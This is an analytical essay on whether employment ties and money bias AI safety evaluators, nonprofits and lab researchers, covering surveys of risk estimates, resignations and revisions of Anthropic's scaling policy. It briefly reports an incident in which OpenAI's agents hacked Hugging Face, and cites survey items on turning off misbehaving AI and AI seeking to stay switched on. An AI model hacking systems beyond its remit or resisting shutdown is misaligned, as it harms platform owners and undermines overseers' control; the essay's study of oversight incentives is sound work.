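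The small number of frontier labs is the main reason to worry about capture. Kempf's analysts had many possible employers whose products they weren't responsible for rating. An evaluator who tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is judging most of the employers that could offer frontier-lab pay. This is closer to the second row of the table, where leniency helps someone get hired. Capture would be less of a concern if the evaluator wanted to work at one lab while testing another's model, since a tough report might then be the best way to show their skill.

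Labs may also want tough evaluators more than banks want tough analysts. A safety team needs people who can find dangerous flaws before a model's release, and someone who missed them at METR or Apollo would be a poor recruit. A policy department, which has to persuade governments that the lab's models are safe, might prefer someone whose reports were reassuring. An evaluator's incentives could therefore depend on which department they hope to join.

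Evaluators do some of their work in public, where it can show their skill. METR, for example, published an investigation after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone, including people at other labs, can read it and judge its quality.

Other choices are less visible. An evaluator may have to decide which tests to run, whether to ask for more time, and how to word a conclusion after the lab objects. The lab would know if the evaluator conceded on any of these, but the public probably wouldn't. This resembles the limitation of the SEC study, because a dangerous behaviour that nobody tested for is as hard to find in the records as a case that nobody brought.

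Some of an evaluator's conclusions are easier for others to check than others. If a report finds that a model can't help someone break into a computer network, users may prove it wrong within weeks of the release. A mistaken conclusion that the model would never turn against its developers could look right for years. Warnings are also hard to check, since a lab that takes one seriously will delay or change the model, and then nobody learns what would have happened. Skill-signalling should therefore work better for tests of specific abilities than for the most important judgements, which are about catastrophe.

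The best study would copy the research on credit analysts. It would compare evaluators' ratings of models from labs they later joined to their ratings of other labs' models, using a second evaluator's findings on the same models as a benchmark. But teams usually write evaluation reports together, which makes it hard to attribute a lenient conclusion to one person. The sample would also be small, because even at the UK institute, few researchers will have moved to a lab whose models they tested.

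### Bringing lab experience to an evaluator

Benton's move raises a different concern, that people from industry may stay loyal to it. He worked under Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and still describes his former colleagues with sympathy. At METR he may have to judge their work.

Evidence on this kind of move is thin. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in how cases ended for SEC lawyers who had previously worked for private firms, but they had far less data on lawyers' earlier careers. A newer study of SEC staff who review company filings did find a bias among those hired from industry. This bias fades over several years as their old professional identities weaken, according to the McCombs School of Business's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*

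Benton could also be biased against the labs. He criticised them publicly after he left, so reassuring findings would make his departure look less justified. If he still owns Anthropic shares, which his essay doesn't mention, they could bias him in the labs' favour. It would be unfair to assume that any of these incentives will determine what he writes. METR also gains someone who knows from experience how a lab does its safety work, which an evaluator who has never worked at one would find hard to match.

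Moves into the labs can also do good. Kempf cites Forster and Shive (2016), who found that financial companies took significantly less risk after hiring former regulators. A former evaluator might similarly persuade a lab to run tests it would have skipped. But those companies may have hired regulators because they had already decided to be more careful, and the same could be true of a lab.

For government institutes, losing good people may be a bigger problem than favouritism, because even an honest institute will miss dangers if its most experienced testers keep leaving. In data from Lucca and colleagues, bank regulators typically stayed six years, but those with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later.

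### Nonprofits that expect money from lab staff

A nonprofit can depend on a lab even if none of the nonprofit's staff want to work there, because lab employees are potential donors. The Anthropic employee who replied to Joe Carlsmith's critics has pledged to donate, and safety nonprofits are an obvious place for donations like that to go.

There is no public total for what lab staff have given or promised to safety nonprofits, but even a small share of their wealth would be large relative to the field. One percent of Anthropic's $232.5 billion pool of staff equity is about $2.3 billion. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per person per year, that would employ all of the roughly 350 technical safety researchers at nonprofits and small companies for 22 years. A nonprofit's director could have money on that scale in mind even without a firm promise.

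A nonprofit funded with Anthropic shares probably depends much more on its donors' goodwill than on the share price. If it expected gifts of shares worth $20 million and published a critical report that lowered the share price by 2%, it would lose $400,000. If the report annoyed its donors so much that they halved their gifts, it would lose $10 million. Donors could remove the share-price risk by selling the shares and giving cash, but the nonprofit would still have to stay on good terms with them.

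Family ties can also matter. Holden Karnofsky helped build Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, he acknowledged a significant conflict of interest. He added that he would not be impartial even if his wife sold all her shares, because she would still be running the company. He has also said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, and someone who cared only about Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to say that.

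Donors from the labs may welcome criticism. Those who share the fears Benton described among his former colleagues would have little use for a nonprofit that always reassured them, and could prefer to fund a tough evaluator, just as specialist law firms preferred tough SEC lawyers.

But donors might welcome warnings about AI in general and still dislike the conclusion that their own company is making things worse. Zarkesh thought Anthropic's staff had reasons to think poorly of its competitors, and a nonprofit that relied on the staff's donations might come to share that opinion. It would then be as alarmed about AI as any other safety group but less critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Researchers could look for this by comparing what nonprofits wrote about each lab before and after its staff began donating to them. They would need to allow for real differences between the labs and for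 donors' tendency to choose groups that already agree with them.

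## How views on AI risk differ inside and outside the labs

If working at a lab makes safety researchers complacent, they should rate the risk of a catastrophe lower than similar researchers elsewhere do. The main surveys don't show this, but none of them tested it properly. Most don't report results by employer, and those that do include very few safety researchers from the labs. Even a clear gap could arise because less worried people are more willing to join the labs.

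### What safety researchers say

The survey that comes closest to comparing views inside and outside the labs is five years old. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at employers including OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford. One was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (38%) replied, and their median answer was 30%. One respondent answered 2% and another 96%.

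Only 27 respondents named their employer, and none named DeepMind. Five worked with Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. The other 22 came from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and two university groups. Bensinger showed employers as colours on a chart but didn't calculate an average for each. He does mention a single technical safety researcher at OpenAI who answered 30%, the same as the overall median.

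The number of people at OpenAI who received the survey is a guess, because Beth Barnes, who worked there at the time, posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and asked only those who fitted the description to reply. Bensinger also warned that some respondents knew he thought the risk was high, which may have affected their answers.

A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, also has no published results by employer. It reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine put it at 70% or more.

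Answers at the summit varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, that small surveys can detect only large differences between groups. If two groups of six people had the same spread, their averages would have to differ by about 27 points before we could be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't due to chance.

One commenter objected that the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared a set of views. Another listed several camps in the field and described the one around Anthropic as more positive about racing than the camp that dominated the summit. If that is right, asking researchers how likely extinction is could miss the main disagreement between Anthropic's staff and other safety researchers.

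### Industry and academia

Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in both industry and academia. Among people who had thought more about the subject, it was 9%.

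This result is weak evidence about the labs because "industry" covers every kind of company, and most of these researchers presumably worked on neither frontier models nor safety. Opinion was also changing quickly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Who is surveyed can affect the results far more than an employer plausibly could. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly adapted version of the same question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical, and the same is true of safety researchers, who chose a career in preventing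 it.

A third survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), separates safety researchers from other respondents. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large AI conference, and got 111 responses. He says this response rate of about 10% is in line with similar surveys. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

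| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers were much more worried than the other two groups. Industry staff were slightly less worried than academics on two of these statements, but the survey included only 18 people from industry, so the differences could easily be chance. It included just ten safety researchers, and probably only seven of them answered these questions, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship in Cambridge and not from a lab, so the table compares kinds of work more than kinds of employer.

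### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from safety research, including scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Another idea was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

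Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may read more about them. A small experiment in Field's survey bears on this. He randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short pieces warning about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, then asked for their views again. Concern rose a little, but not enough to rule out chance. With only 87 people spread over four articles, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading is very different from years of study.

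Differences in how well people know the safety arguments complicate any comparison of lab staff with academics. Suppose lab staff were more worried but also knew the arguments better. If an analyst compared only people who knew them equally well, the gap might disappear. But if the staff had learned the arguments at work, the job would have made them more worried, and adjusting for knowledge would hide that effect.

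In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on interviews with 25 researchers. They had invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Twenty called AI that automates AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

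On the automation of AI research, at least, participants from labs tended to take the danger more seriously than academics did. Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation, while several academics thought it would need fundamental breakthroughs. Most of the participants who had little concern about the risks were also academics. Everyone from a lab said that colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios, and one praised the leaders for raising their own worries.

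Some participants from the labs explained the difference as a selection effect, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. One thought the difference came from watching progress from inside, because he had seen confident objections fail every couple of years. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have to impress investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do. The four people who had left labs held mixed views about how clear the path is, but they are too few to settle which explanation is right.

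The 25 participants were AI researchers of many kinds, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the answers for their charts. The interviews are better evidence of how people at labs and universities reason than of how many hold each opinion.

### Two beliefs inside one estimate

The investors matter because a risk estimate combines two beliefs that a financial stake could push in opposite directions:

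*risk of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does*

Lab employees with shares have a reason to hope that AI will become very powerful, since that would make their company valuable. They also have a reason to hope that it will be safe. An academic might think there is a 20% chance of very powerful AI within 20 years and a 50% chance that it would be disastrous, while a lab researcher might put those chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both would give a 10% chance of disaster in a survey, although they disagree about how likely very powerful AI is and how dangerous it would be. The lab researcher could even give a higher overall chance of disaster than the academic while being far too optimistic about safety.

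The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, has asked questions that separate the two beliefs. In May and June 2026, it asked for the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The published summary doesn't divide the experts by employer, so it doesn't show whether lab staff are more optimistic than outsiders when both assume the same pace of AI progress.

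*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of AI company employees with those of academic economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, but on the economy rather than AI risk. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The typical AI company employee therefore doesn't seem to have an unusual view of economic growth, though this is weak evidence of what they think about catastrophe.

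Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 339 experts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be exaggerating, but the experts have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In spring 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

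Comparing separate surveys can't make up for the missing comparisons, because the surveys define disaster so differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the five years to 2030. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities if nobody took further precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. But for Saeri and colleagues, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. They also collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which limits the influence of any one expert's interests but hides whether experts with a commercial interest answered differently.

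### Alarm inside the labs

In September 2026, lab employees began to state their fears more bluntly than usual. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

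Hubinger's 10% and the median of 25% at the February summit don't show whether he is more or less worried than safety researchers elsewhere, because his estimate covers ten years and the summit's covers the rest of the century. A risk of 10% in every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but if nearly all the danger falls in the next ten years, the total would be little more than 10%. Hubinger also gave his figure as a minimum, and he was referring to everyone being killed, while the summit's question included permanent disempowerment.

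Fear of AI extends beyond a few senior people at Anthropic. Nolan reports that by September, more than 1,300 AI company employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

The letter and Hubinger's statement show that lab jobs don't make everyone who takes one complacent, but the jobs could make researchers less worried than they would otherwise be. A researcher who would have put the risk at 30% at a university, but puts it at 15% after joining a lab, would still be alarmed enough to sign the letter.

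We also don't know what share of lab staff agree with the letter. Olson counted more than 11,000 people at four labs, so even if all of the first 1,134 signatories had worked there, they would have made up only about a tenth of the staff. Some people who didn't sign may have disagreed, while others may have been busy or nervous, or thought the letter too weak.

Signing also doesn't show what someone thinks their own company should do. The letter called for tools to slow everyone down together, so an employee could sign it and still believe their lab should go as fast as it can until such tools exist.

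### What people believe and what they can say

Public statements are an unreliable guide to private beliefs, because employers can penalise people for expressing some opinions. In the best-known case, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned.

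Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign, expecting to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

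While the terms were in force, outsiders could infer very little about former OpenAI employees' views from their silence. Suppose 100 people resigned, 40 of them had serious concerns about safety, and 38 of those 40 signed the agreement and kept quiet. The public would have heard from two critics and might have concluded that the other 98 were content.

OpenAI's terms are gone, but current and former lab staff still face other limits on what they can publish. Joe Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026, wrote two internal documents about planning for high-risk situations and making the company more accountable. He would like to share them, but says in *Why I Left Anthropic* that confidentiality agreements prevent him.

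Lab leaders' statements can change without their beliefs changing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of its review of AI companies, notes that Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have become less worried about AI, or more worried about regulation or Chinese competitors. He may also have been adapting his message to a new government. The institute also says that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks, but these communications reflect what the company chooses to publicise, not necessarily what its researchers think.

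Academics also feel pressure to keep quiet, but about different things. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that discussing AI risk scenarios in a university might cost people their funding. A PhD student said that academics who raise them risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is common, academics' public statements understate their worry, and a comparison based on those statements would exaggerate how much academics and lab researchers differ.

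Hubinger's post shows that Anthropic's employees can say publicly that AI may kill everyone and that their employer has no plan to prevent it. This is more freedom than former OpenAI employees had before May 2024. But warning of existential risk doesn't contradict the company, and outsiders can't tell how many employees think Anthropic should stop.

### What the resignations tell us

People who resign over safety have usually given something up, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. Coxon, who forfeited all his Anthropic shares, told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

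Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI gave him more reason to keep quiet than to speak. Although a warning that damaged Anthropic could in theory help OpenAI, its main competitor, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and strict new rules would probably hurt both.

Coxon's case is weaker evidence about safety researchers in particular. He worked on pretraining, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), so his job was to help make models more capable. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought that colleagues sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh, who had a different job at Anthropic, made a similar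 complaint in his letter, though both belonged to the small minority who left and spoke publicly.

Sharma, a safety researcher, spent two years at Anthropic, where he studied why AI models flatter their users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, he praised his colleagues' sincerity and kindness. But he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He said people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

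In his letter, Sharma describes people who know what they value but have trouble acting on it. He gives no examples, so readers can't judge how serious the lapses were. He doesn't accuse anyone of underestimating the risk. His reasons for leaving were also broader than AI safety. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, and he was thinking of studying poetry.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism matters because his job would have shown him how the company turned its test results into public claims. But a complaint about culture could mean that staff didn't believe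 in the danger, or that managers overruled staff who did.

Benton left for METR while Hubinger, his former manager, stayed, though the two seem to agree about the danger of AI. Benton writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person, and he vouches for Hubinger's sincerity.

Since they agree that the danger is real, they must disagree about something else. Benton doubts that the political will to restrain AI will emerge while the frontier is hidden from the public, and he hopes to change that at METR. He doesn't single out Anthropic as the problem, and he says the company was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Someone with the same fears could reasonably decide that they can best reduce the risk from inside the company building the models.

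### Accepting the race without doubting the danger

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic staff, in his account, understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no competitor would be as responsible.

Researchers with very different views of the risk can both stay at a lab and keep building. One might put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while another puts it at 30% but thinks it would still be 30% if they resigned. Neither sees much reason to leave, so a survey about risk would easily distinguish them, but a record of who resigned would not.

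An alarming test result might change the first researcher's mind, but the second already expects such results. The second would be more interested in evidence that a competitor would slow down too, or that a government could enforce a pause. This may be why so many lab employees signed a letter calling for tools to slow the whole industry.

Working at a lab could still lead researchers to accept the AI race, because people can reduce cognitive dissonance by deciding that their own choices make no difference. They can then stay without lowering their estimate of the danger, which would explain why many people at a lab could be frightened but rarely leave. But they may be right that a single resignation changes very little.

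Coxon's comparison is limited because he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, and he may have noticed different things as he became more worried. Field and colleagues found that all the current lab researchers they interviewed were used to discussing dangerous scenarios at work, so not everyone at labs other than Anthropic ignores them. But people can discuss a danger often without taking it to heart, which was Coxon's complaint about OpenAI.

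### How departures change the views of those who stay

How far a lab's average risk estimate falls when worried people resign depends on how many leave and how much their views differ from everyone else's:

*fall in the average = (share who leave ÷ share who stay) × (leavers' average − everyone's average)*

According to the 2025 estimates, Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers. Suppose their average estimate of the risk was 25%, and two people who averaged 50% resigned. The average among the other 38 would fall by only 1.3 points. Lowering it by ten points would take 11 or 12 such resignations. So a few famous resignations can't explain a large gap between lab staff and outsiders, but a steady loss of worried people over several years could.

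Departures also change the average estimate in the groups that people join. If the same two researchers moved to a nonprofit with ten staff and an average estimate of 30%, the nonprofit's average would rise to 33%. The gap between its average and the lab's would grow from 5 points to almost 10, even though no one had changed their opinion.

New recruits can have a larger effect than either. If a lab's safety team puts the risk at 25% on average, and the lab doubles the team in a year by hiring people who put it at 15%, the average falls to 20% even if nobody resigns. Recruits can also raise the average, for example if people who are more worried come to believe, after alarming incidents, that they are needed inside.

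Unvested shares also discourage worried employees from leaving. An employee who puts the risk at 50% but stays for the money raises the lab's average estimate. Some of these people may leave once Anthropic's employees can sell most of their shares. The average would then fall even if nobody had changed their mind, and critics might wrongly conclude that wealth had made the remaining staff less worried.

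Resignations may also eventually change the views of those who stay, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have objected in meetings, and without them the others hear fewer reasons for concern. But a resignation can have the opposite effect. Hubinger and Samuel Marks both spoke out in response to Coxon's resignation, and it led Benton to write his essay earlier than he had planned. Only surveys that keep following people after they leave could show which effect is stronger.

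## Whether lab work changes what researchers accept as good practice

Two researchers can agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but disagree about whether to build it. Judging whether anyone should take that risk is separate from estimating it, and depends partly on what each researcher expects to happen if their lab holds back. Working at a lab could change a researcher's judgement without changing their estimate.

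A researcher might judge a release by an absolute standard, which limits the danger from the lab's own model:

*release only if the risk from this model is below a fixed limit*

Or they might use a marginal standard, which compares the world with the release to the world without it:

*release if the total risk with the release is lower than the total risk without it*

Suppose a researcher joins a lab believing that no company should release a model with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe. She puts the risk of the lab's next model at 5%, so she opposes releasing it. Her colleagues then persuade her that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead with a model that has an 8% risk. If only the leading company's model matters, releasing her lab's model cuts the total risk from 8% to 5%. She now supports the release, though she still puts the model's risk at 5%.

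She may be right if the rival really would take over and is more dangerous. But the marginal standard sets no upper limit on risk, so a company could also use it to justify a model with a 50% risk if the rival's had 80%. The rival's staff can use the same argument. If each company's employees think the other's model is more dangerous, both companies go ahead, though at least one group must be wrong.

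A survey could detect this kind of change by asking researchers how risky a release would be, and then how much risk they would accept if competitors weren't going to wait.

### Anthropic's early position

Zarkesh described from memory how Anthropic's strategy drifted, and the company's own documents show when part of the change happened. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) said that the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. The company had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

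In the same document, Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed to work with the largest models because many of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. It said safety research should not speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Someone who accepted this reasoning in 2023 could support much of what the company did later without changing their mind.

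Anthropic also said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safety procedures, according to the policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

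The promise was never entirely unconditional, and the conditions changed over time:

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How competitors could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | If its models outran its safety measures | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | If it lacked safeguards that kept the risk of catastrophic harm acceptable | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
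| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors could show strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them | It makes no promise to delay in other situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Version 3.0's promises to delay are narrower than they appear in the table. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

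Anthropic had made smaller changes before 2026. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline made teams test often when they should have been improving the tests. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one anyway.

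We would expect a series of small relaxations, each with a plausible reason, if a company's standards were slipping, but also if it had written its first policy before it knew which rules worked. Not all of the changes were relaxations, since Anthropic also added new danger thresholds in 2024 and 2025.

### The removal of the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.0, the company explains that it had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now thinks the combined risk from all developers is what matters. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough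 to prepare for.

This is a change from an absolute standard to a marginal one. Anthropic's view of what safety requires changed much less. It still says that a developer of AI that can automate research would probably need security roughly at RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic used to present that level of security as something it would achieve itself. Version 3.0 recommends it for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

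Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy, for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They point out that the old exception for competitors already made every commitment conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It kept all the safeguards already in place.

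Anthropic also added a requirement that it publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it decided to proceed. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding.

### The company's reasons

The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives several reasons beyond competition and says the views are his own.

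He thought the next set of requirements was unachievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company's models would be capable enough to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince the public that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period might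 seem to be raising a false alarm.

One of his reasons is that the old rule put pressure on people's risk estimates. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, at great cost. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

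Some public evidence suggests that these decisions had become difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced both thresholds with one based on the old upper threshold.

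If Karnofsky is right, a strict standard for acceptable risk can bias estimates of that risk. An employee who would have to stop work if the estimate were 10% has a reason to estimate 3% instead. If a 10% estimate wouldn't stop the work, the employee can report it honestly, but the company may then go ahead anyway. Which standard is better depends on whether anyone outside the company acts on the honest estimate.

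### What critics made of it

Williams and Freund at first worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led governments to act, and they expected a much weaker reaction to a report that admits high risk but defends the release. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still thought that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should push harder for strong regulation.

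In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. But he thought breaking the commitments openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

Others felt misled. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast (as Odysseus was bound, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens). The commenter said employees had contrasted the policy with any vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities, and had asked critics to hold the company to it.

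Another commenter thought Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. If so, some researchers may have joined on terms that the company later withdrew. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but was surprised by how few people said who had promised what or which decisions had depended on it. In his own post, he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

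### Whether individuals changed their minds

A new company policy doesn't show that any researcher's views have changed. Karnofsky says he never thought careful companies should slow down alone. METR's 2023 introduction to scaling policies, published more than a year before he joined Anthropic full-time, supports him. It suggested letting companies continue if others were rushing ahead, as long as they admitted that this was no longer safe. His critics quote other things he wrote in 2023 about the value of agreeing to pause under certain conditions. He replies that he was hoping for regulation, not voluntary pauses.

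He does say that he now considers binding commitments harder to get right than he once thought. He reached this view while advising Anthropic and then working there. He may have learned it from watching the policy in use, or the job may have influenced him, and his marriage to Anthropic's president gives critics another reason for suspicion. Others at the company could check specific claims in his account, such as which security projects the old policy favoured and which it crowded out.

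Supporters of the new policy give different reasons for it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had earlier defended the old policy, and critics had quoted that defence. The participant said the old policy's value had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now looked extremely unlikely, and so had come to favour openness about risk instead. Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was not a recent discovery and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws that experience with the policy had revealed.

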